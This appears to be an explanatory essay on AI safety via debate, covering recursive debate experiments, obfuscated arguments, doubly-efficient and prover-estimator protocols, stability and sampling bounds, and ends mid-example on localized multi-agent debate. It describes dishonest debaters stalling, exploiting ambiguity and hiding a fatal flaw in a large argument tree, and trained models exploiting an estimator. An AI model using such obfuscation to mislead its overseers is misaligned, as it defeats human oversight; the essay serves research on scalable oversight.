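The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder goes through the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code the program relies on), and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one.

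| Claim in dispute | What a judge would need to settle it |
|---|---|
| The code change is correct | A full understanding of the change |
| One function gives the right value for one input | An understanding of that function |
| One library call behaves as the coder says | Knowledge of the library |
| The documentation matches the production version | A look at the version number |

The judge never has to read the whole change. But whether the version number settles the dispute depends on how well the debaters argued. The production version might differ from the documented one and still return the same value for this input, in which case a competent coder would say so instead of letting the debate end on the version number.

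If the versions match, the judge accepts the whole change after checking one fact. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, explained the reasoning on the podcast AXRP (2021). If a tree contains a flaw, the debaters can follow it down to a leaf, so reaching a sound leaf is evidence that the whole tree is sound. This works only if the reviewer can find the flaw. If the reviewer overlooks a security hole and attacks the library call instead, the coder wins and the insecure code goes into production.

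In return, the judge has very little to check: even in an argument with 1,000 leaves, a recursive debate visits only one.

### What happened when people tried it

*Writeup*, a 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater defended the correct answer to a question and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The report gives no measured success rate.

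In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The judges were online crowd workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

Dishonest debaters could avoid giving a clear answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side stalled by pretending not to know what "varying" meant, and added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. A dishonest debater could also break the problem into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

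The team responded by adding recursion. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither gained from going first or last. Each then conceded or challenged every objection. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection became the subject of the next round. When no challenged objection remained, or the debate reached a fixed depth, the judge picked the winner of the last round, who then won the whole debate.

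These rules exposed another problem, ambiguity. A dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The second range contains two primes only if "between" includes 5, in which case the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second has only one prime. The debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that part correct.

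The same thing happened in the physics debates, where it was harder to explain within the character limit. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water but doesn't make the tub overflow, or the ice and air together, which displace the same amount as before. The honest debater could point this out, but judges didn't reliably follow. Recursion can hide this kind of trick. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that judges who see only the leaves may not notice when a term changes meaning from one sub-claim to another. Barnes and colleagues let their judges read the earlier rounds for context, which helps but takes time.

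The main remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which part would come under attack, and can quote the answer to the judge. In the prime example, the honest debater asks several copies what "between" means. If they say it excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the second count. If they say it includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition. If they disagree, the judge sees the contradiction.

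A developer can easily have a language model answer a question without knowing what came later in the debate, by deleting the later messages and asking again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true or false. People can't erase their memories, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes. In one, which they had not yet tried, each side has two members, and one member leaves the room so that this person can later answer without knowing what happened in the meantime.

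If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long proofs. In practice, the team found cross-examination promising in several examples but had not tested it on a large scale.

Several problems remained:

- The team didn't know what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection, because debaters will adapt their concessions to whatever the judge concludes.
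- Cross-examination rewards a model for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. The team suspected that this game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.
- Judges were told to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. A model that lies a little less may therefore earn no extra reward, so it may never learn to be honest.
- A dishonest debater can make an argument so long or confusing that neither side can find the flaw in it.

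Researchers call the last of these an obfuscated argument. It can't arise in the setting of the 2018 theorem, because the debaters there have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines what debate can guarantee when the honest debater has only a realistic amount of computing power. Its simplest protocol resembles the search in refereed delegation, but some steps of the procedure can be human judgements.

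One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the researcher's instructions are to go through 1,000 studies in order, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, and keep one page of running notes. Debater A reports the final notes, and debater B disputes them.

1. A states what the notes should look like after 500 studies.
2. B says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second.
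3. A states the notes at the middle of that half, B chooses again, and so on.
4. After ten rounds, only one study is left. The judge reads it and checks whether A updated the notes correctly.

In refereed delegation, both servers report their states, but here only A does, and B chooses a half. If A's final notes are wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, whatever A says about the middle. B can find that half by working through the studies. If A's notes are right throughout, B will find no mistake, whichever halves it chooses.

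For a procedure with $T$ steps and notes of size $S$, each honest debater does work proportional to $T\log T$, little more than carrying out the procedure once. The judge does work proportional to $S\log T$, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part in a reasonable time. If human judgements are consistent, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

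The judge still has to read about ten versions of the notes, which would be slow if they ran to hundreds of pages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second protocol, with cross-examination. A writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that B disputes, much as with a circuit of logic gates. They suggest using debate to train models that draft laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

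Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people often disagree, such as whether a study is flawed. Here A must predict how likely a rater is to see a flaw. If A says 75% and B objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number $K$, defined so that if every probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Some ordinary arguments don't meet this condition. If a conclusion requires 1,000 separate judgements all to be right, $K$ can be as high as 1,000, which makes $K^2$ a million.

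A constant number of human judgements can still be a large number. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though these constants were chosen to make the proof work, and the paper's computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The guarantee is also weaker in this version. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, so an overseer would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

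Doubly-efficient debate covers problems for which a person with enough time could check a complete written argument. The researcher doesn't have to supply the procedure, because A can propose a plan and justify each step, and B can attack the justification as well as the work. The method doesn't cover counting the primes of up to 1,000 binary digits one by one, because nobody could write out the steps.

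Writing everything out is a lot of work for the debaters. In the code-review example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers, calls this a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate, where the coder explains only the parts that the reviewer attacks.

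The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which real models may not be able to do. If most raters share a false belief about what makes a study flawed, the protocol will enforce that belief. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

Two debaters may not always be necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing debaters because the main theorems about checking a single, more powerful party fail once a procedure includes human judgements that nobody can express as code. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one party for such procedures.

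### Do language models recurse in practice?

Many recent debate experiments with language models don't use recursion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two models argue in free text for three rounds, under instructions not to concede. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The critic wrote at most 150 words, and in some runs the solver could reply. The judge, a weaker model, read the whole solution and the criticism. Even without recursion, a critic can direct the judge to one faulty line. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later replies made almost no difference. But these designs don't test whether models can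 follow a dispute down several levels of sub-claims, or whether settling the last sub-claim settles the original claim.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a recursive debate using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate starts with the claim that a certain answer is correct. One model, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and a second, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then splits the sub-claim on which it judges the estimator to be most mistaken. When the debate reaches a simple enough claim, a stronger commercial model checks it several times, and the majority result is used.

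Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. It updated the estimator after every round to bring its probabilities closer to the checker's verdicts, and updated the prover after every fifth round based on the rewards it had earned. Guan and Hou planned to compare this setup with a model that answers directly and with a conventional recursive debate, in which an opponent chooses the sub-claim to attack.

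Training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates with no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that even if honesty is the best strategy in theory, models may not learn it through ordinary training.

That is a real concern for any debate method, but this experiment is weak evidence about more capable models. The debaters were very small by 2026 standards, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that size alone doesn't explain the failure, but repeating the experiment with much larger debaters would be a better test. The checker was also far more capable than the debaters, while an overseer who needs debate is usually less capable than them.

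## Why can a flawed argument resist narrowing, and which arguments do not?

Recursive debate works only if the honest debater knows which branch to follow. Barnes, Christiano and their team had hoped capable debaters could do this even in very large arguments, but their experiments with physics problems made them doubt it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

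They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any factors. The honest debater says that it does and cites a primality test, a quick procedure that can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
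2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, so it can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere.

The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the primality test works. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

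In this example, the honest debater may still be able to win. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if the opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. A judge who understands this can trust the honest argument, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat a real debate. They worry instead about arguments where the honest debater can't explain to the judge why a flaw would have been found.

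### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debater then supports each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain and unrelated statements, B and C. The argument now has four leaves:

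| Leaf | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. There is always exactly one false leaf, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, so an argument with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true.

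The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false premises that it is easy to argue for almost anything.

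Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics problem they had been studying. They saw no way to find the flaw except by looking at every claim in the tree. This is an experienced team's impression, since they had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

They also wrote honest arguments for comparison, and these were long and fragile too. Two of the honest trees had about 30 claims each before they were half complete. The two debaters barely disagreed on the individual leaves. Their largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to favor the honest side, and few people can judge a physics claim that precisely.

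An expert's knowledge may not help much, because experts often reach answers in ways a layperson can't follow. A physicist may see at once that an argument about a floating iceberg is wrong because its conclusion conflicts with a principle that has worked in hundreds of other problems. The conflict doesn't show which of the argument's 30 small claims is false, and the physicist's insight is hard to pass on to a judge who hasn't solved those problems.

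Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This is possible if the argument is small enough to check, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion false. Later researchers made robustness a precise condition.

### Why a replayed computation is different

In refereed delegation, a single error among a million steps is easy to find, because an honest server can rerun the program to get the correct state at any midpoint. But when a debater splits an argument about factors into two ranges, the honest debater cannot compute anything comparable, so the split doesn't show where the error is.

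*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same contrast in terms of what each debater has to write down. In doubly-efficient debate, obfuscation fails because Alice writes out every step for Bob to check. But this can make the argument far too long. If an AI system has learned shortcuts that settle a question in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out only her own 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that justify the step Bob disputes.

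But Alice can include claims that neither debater can verify among her 1,000 steps. If one of those claims is false, Bob can't tell which step to expand, so the debaters have to expand all million steps and recursion saves no work.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Guan and Hou tested a version of it. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate runs as follows:

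1. Alice gives her answer to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be false together.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
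5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true.

Alice's score depends on whether she predicts Bob's errors. Suppose Bob gave a claim an 80% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply only 50%. Alice earns 0.3 if she said that 80% was too high and loses 0.3 if she said it was too low. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimate and counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Later rounds carry more weight, and Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

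To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all hold. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 90%, and adds that exactly one of them is false. These figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing by comparing them. She then picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true, and she earns 0.1. One time out of ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. Her average is

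$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Now suppose that the claim and all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same figures. Alice can pick any sub-claim, say that 90% is too low, and earn 0.1 every time. The protocol therefore rewards honesty even though neither debater finds a flaw. But the reward is small, and with 1,000 sub-claims it would fall to 0.001. A developer would have to run a huge number of debates before such a difference affected training.

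### Stable arguments

For this reason, the protocol guarantees a reward only for arguments that meet a stability condition. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim's value is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors coincide. In the example with ten sub-claims, if exactly one error always occurs, each value can be wrong with a probability of only 10% while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 10.

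The stability condition limits how well Bob can hide a lie. If he is completely wrong about the main claim, he must be wrong by at least $1/\rho$ about some sub-claim, or else contradict himself. With $\rho = 4$, his error can shrink from 100% to 25% in one round and to about 6% in the next. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes by $\rho$ every round, so whenever Bob switches to the truth or the judge's verdict exposes him, an honest Alice earns more than she has lost so far.

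The first version of the protocol, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the values of others. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in that version's main theorem. The revised paper of July 2026 defines stability using the overall probability that each sub-claim is wrong.

The revised theorem has two parts. If Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-claim in it, her average score is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, whatever Bob does. If she answers falsely, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average score across all questions at or below

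$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ as small as he likes by doing more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, her guaranteed score is 1/256, while up to one point is at stake in the last round. The signal is still weak for an argument of modest depth.

This guarantee holds on average across a set of questions, and doesn't ensure that the judge can recognize the truth in each debate. Bob might be badly wrong about one question and right about many others. A developer could use the protocol to train a model that usually answers correctly, but it is less useful to an overseer who has to settle one particular dispute.

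The theorem also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof builds the strategy through many small corrections, each of which requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction. The size of the strategy grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per round, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar with much less computation.

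Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained in a discussion of the 2025 version that the protocol is meant for two copies of the same model, or two similar models. If Alice is much stronger, she may know where the flaw is and avoid it in ways Bob can't anticipate.

The protocol rejects a true argument if it isn't stable, so Alice can answer honestly and still lose. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell honest, fragile arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and this protocol doesn't do that. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

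There is little practical evidence either way. Guan and Hou's training runs with one-billion-parameter models failed, and models with three billion and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol. They used shallow debates and did not measure obfuscation, so it is still unknown whether the protocol prevents it in practice.

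### Object or sample

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. In each round:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the agreed aggregation rule doesn't then yield her claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how easily a few wrong answers could reverse the conclusion. If the result is above a limit set at the start, Alice loses.
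3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation. The next round is about that sub-claim.

After $d$ rounds, the judge checks the one remaining leaf. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and doesn't have to know, or even estimate, whether any of them is true. Fractional block sensitivity measures this dependence and gives the same number as $\rho$ in the stability condition.

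To define it, take Alice's answers to the sub-claims and the aggregation rule. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them changed and the rest stayed the same, would reverse the conclusion. Give every sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \ge 0$, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

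$$\rho = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{B \text{ containing } i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

$\rho$ counts the separate ways the conclusion could be wrong, discounting those that rely on the same sub-claims. If any one of 50 errors would make the conclusion wrong, those 50 ways share no sub-claims and $\rho$ is 50. If many errors have to happen together, the possible combinations overlap heavily and $\rho$ is low.

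Problems of this kind are called linear programs, and each has a mirror image, its dual, with the same solution value. Here the dual gives a weight $t_i \ge 0$ to each sub-claim, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \text{ in } B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

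Bob solves this version because it also gives him his sampling probabilities. He picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$.

### Checking a literature by sampling

Consider again the claim that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the field has 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, are good evidence. A majority needs 50. If Alice is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be bad. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so any 17 of them have a total weight of 1. The sum of the weights is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with shares instead of whole papers. At least one sixth of the field must be bad, out of the two thirds that Alice named, so

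$$\rho = \frac{2/3}{1/6} = 4.$$

If Bob picks one of Alice's papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. Ten random picks would expose a false claim about 94% of the time, and the judge would have read only ten papers.

If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers are good evidence, each of the 50 is a sensitive block on its own, so $\rho$ is 50 and all 50 need checking. The general pattern for 99 papers is:

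| Alice's claim | Bad papers needed to overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 50 good papers | 1 | 50 |
| A majority, with 55 good papers | 6 | 9.2 |
| A majority, with 66 good papers | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority, with 80 good papers | 31 | 2.6 |
| A majority, with 99 good papers | 50 | 2.0 |
| All 99 papers are good | 1 | 99 |

In the last two rows, Alice vouches for all 99 papers. $\rho$ is 2.0 when her conclusion still holds with 49 bad papers, and 99 when it holds only if none are bad. If a rule requires all $n$ sub-claims to hold, $\rho$ is $n$, because a single false sub-claim can reverse the conclusion.

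A narrow majority is also a problem for honest debaters. If 50 of the 99 papers are good, Alice is right to claim a majority, but Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. If only 49 are good and Alice correctly denies a majority, her argument is just as fragile, because one more good paper would reverse the answer. Losing under this protocol therefore doesn't show that a claim is false. To win, Alice would have to support her answer another way, such as with a small group of large trials that nearly all agree. She needs only one stable decomposition, even if every other one is fragile.

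### Several levels

Deciding whether a paper is correct may itself require a debate. The catch probability for such a deeper argument follows from the dual. Suppose Alice's claim is false, but her answers to the sub-claims support it under the aggregation rule. Then some of those answers must be false. Correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion, so the false answers form a sensitive block. By the definition of the dual, their weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$, the probability that Bob picks a false answer is at least

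$$\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If he does, Alice has to defend a false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies again. After $d$ rounds, the probability that she is still defending a false claim, or has already lost, is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho} \times \frac{1}{\rho} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{\rho} = \rho^{-d}.$$

The judge then checks the leaf and finds that Alice's answer is wrong.

For three levels with $\rho = 4$, this probability is at least 1 in 64. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, a full check would cover $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. Bob would need at most 64 debates on average to expose a false claim, and at most 191 to expose it with 95% certainty. An honest Alice wins every debate if the judge never makes a mistake. That assumption becomes more demanding as the number of checks grows.

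If an argument is not stable, sampling its sub-claims is no better than checking them all. When all 99 sub-claims must hold at each level, Bob's chance of catching a lie can be as low as 1 in 970,299. Stable arguments also become harder to check as they get deeper. At $\rho = 4$, ten levels would require about a million debates, so a shallow argument with many independent supports is much easier to check than a deep one.

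Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one covers every question, not just the average, and doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying. If Alice is right and has a stable argument, she wins by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. Bob can expose a wrong answer by following the fixed procedure, no matter how Alice defends it. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Li and colleagues expect it to make training easier, but they report no experiments testing this.

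Alice still has to answer every sub-claim in each round correctly, including those Bob never picks. For 99 papers, that means knowing which ones contain a serious error.

### A lower bound, and ways round it

Could a cleverer protocol need fewer checks? Li and colleagues prove that none can do substantially better for arguments of this kind, as long as the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. Any method that reaches the right conclusion with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs at least

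$$(1 - 2\delta)\,\rho^d$$

checks. For 64 and a success rate of 95%, that is 58 checks. The protocol's 191 is about three times as many, and the gap doesn't grow with the size of the argument.

The proof puts errors where a checker is least likely to look. Suppose a checker reads ten of the 50 papers in the fragile example. However the checker chooses them, at least one paper has no more than a 20% chance of being read. If that paper is bad and the others are good, the checker will usually miss it. The same reasoning shows that in an argument with several levels, there is always a set of errors that reverses the conclusion and that $m$ checks find with probability at most $m/\rho^d$.

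The bound counts the checks made by Bob and the judge together, including each time Bob predicts what a person would say, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate. There, the judge may need only one check, but the debaters have to go through the whole tree.

It also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If ten steps of a cost estimate all use the same exchange rate, checking the rate once is enough for all ten. An argument with thousands of leaves may therefore be easier to check than its size suggests.

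Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to drop its assumption that a checker who learns that one paper is bad learns nothing about the others. Real human judgements are often related. For example, a reader who finds invented data in one paper would look at the same researcher's other papers first. *How to Avoid Debate* models such relations by assuming that all the answers fit a simple algebraic formula, but nobody has shown that human judgements do. Other famous results in complexity theory get much further by examining how the answers are computed. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for people, since it would amount to reading the code of human judgement.

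Bob could also try to expose claims that Alice can't know to be true. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says no and one of his primes is in that range, he can prove her wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores this idea. It works only if Bob can make problems that look like Alice's but whose answers he knows, and for some puzzles based on hash functions, making even one example with a known solution is too hard. Alice could also answer that she doesn't know. Bob would then have to show that his problem is about as hard as hers, and researchers have not found a usable way to define that.

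### Arguments with a single crux

A dispute is ideal for an overseer when it has a single crux, because one check then settles it. The hospital's cost estimate seemed to be such a case. But when one step can decide the outcome, one hidden error can make the conclusion wrong. If Alice claims that all 12 steps of an estimate are correct, $\rho$ is 12, the highest possible value for 12 steps. Sampling is least useful for the arguments that would be easiest to settle if the overseer knew which step to check.

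The value of $\rho$ depends on what Alice claims as well as on the rule. Suppose she says instead that estimate B is wrong because of step 7, and that the other 11 steps are fine. Only finding that step 7 is correct would reverse this conclusion, so $\rho$ is 1 and Bob always picks step 7. A claim that a particular step is wrong therefore takes a single check, which makes it easier to test than a claim that every step is correct. In the hospital's case, the second estimate pointed to the exchange rate. Without that estimate, an overseer would have had to go through the steps one by one.

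In the literature with 66 good papers, by contrast, no single paper is a crux, so Alice and Bob could settle a dispute about any one of them without changing the conclusion. No single check can decide the argument, but it is much safer to rely on when nobody can locate the errors.

An overseer can sometimes ask for a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Bob can respond with low probabilities, and Alice then has to offer something better, such as a large set of tests that together make correct behaviour likely even if some of them are poor. In 2025, using the original definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence.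 They also noted that somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. Sixty-six papers that all rely on the same faulty survey are hardly better than one, and if everyone has accepted a simple majority rule, the debate won't correct for the shared flaw.

It is not yet known whether most important questions have sturdy arguments. Barnes suspects that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have used more independent lines of evidence. But she also notes that a model may know things that no short, stable argument can support, such as how to translate a language learned without any example translations. For these cases, she would like a protocol that recognizes when the debaters would have been able to find a flaw. The primality test shows why this would help. Its proof fails if any step is wrong, but this fragility does little harm because a mathematician can quickly tell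 whether a proposed step is true.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that software could check mathematical proofs, where every step must hold, and debate could handle empirical claims with plenty of overlapping evidence. The hospital's estimate fits neither group, because all 12 of its steps have to be right and no software can check how often a scanner will break down in its eighth year.

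## How reliably can the first diverging or wrong step be found in written reasoning?

The hospital's cost estimates were easy to compare because they listed the same steps in the same order. Two models that write in prose rarely do this. One may cover in one sentence what the other spreads over five steps. They may also take the parts of the problem in a different order, or use different methods that are both valid.

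*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives the example of a pupil counting the kitchens in a space station. The reference solution takes three steps. The pupil takes six and introduces an unknown, x, and the two solutions share no intermediate quantity until the pupil's fourth step. A line-by-line comparison would show a difference immediately, long before the pupil's mistake of forgetting to work out the total for the whole station.

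Solutions can reach the same correct answer through different steps. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to six models in seven languages. They paired correct solutions by the same model in different languages and matched their steps by meaning. The average similarity of the matched steps ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0 is the level of unrelated sentences and 1 is that of a direct translation. The order of the steps agreed even less, at 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order. Comparing whole responses gave much higher similarity, at 0.77 to 0.86. Language explains part of the difference, since two English solutions to reworded versions of a question matched more closely, but whole responses still looked more alike than their steps did.

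A tool that reported every unmatched step as a disagreement would overwhelm an overseer with harmless differences. It has to separate out the differences that are conflicts, which requires comparing what the steps mean, and hashes can't be used for that.

One way to avoid matching steps is to have both models continue the same text. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a 0.6-billion-parameter model write solutions to mathematics problems. They compared its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one) with those of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. This is close to refereed delegation, because both models start each step from the same state. The models disagreed seriously on about 8% of the tokens, mostly early in the solution and often where the smaller model was choosing a plan. When the larger model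 chose those tokens and the smaller model wrote the rest, the smaller model recovered much of the larger model's performance.

The method requires two models with the same vocabulary and access to their probabilities. It also assumes the larger model's choice is correct, so it can show where the models differ but not which one is right. Many of the differences it finds are choices of plan, which would be hard for a judge to rule on because they are neither true nor false.

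### Debating only the first conflict

Localized Multi-Agent Debate, the system of Gao and colleagues, works on ordinary prose. It runs three copies of one model with different amounts of randomness:

1. Each copy answers the question and explains its reasoning. If the answers agree, the process stops.
2. The model turns each explanation into an ordered list of single claims.
3. It reads the lists from the top, describes the first conflict, and names the step in each list that gives rise to it.
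4. Each copy receives its own steps up to that point and a short description of the rival claims. It then defends or revises its position.
5. The model writes a replacement claim with supporting quotations. A guard admits the claim only if it keeps to the subject and relation in the question and every quotation appears word for word in the source text.
6. An admitted claim joins a shared record, which later rounds don't reopen. The copies answer again from that record. If the guard rejects the claim, a majority vote decides the answer.

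In one of their examples, the question is who was the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. The copies had passages about the family and produced these steps:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The 2nd Earl's father was the 1st Earl | 1. The same | 1. The same |
| 2. The 1st Earl's father was the 2nd Baronet | 2. The same | 2. The same |
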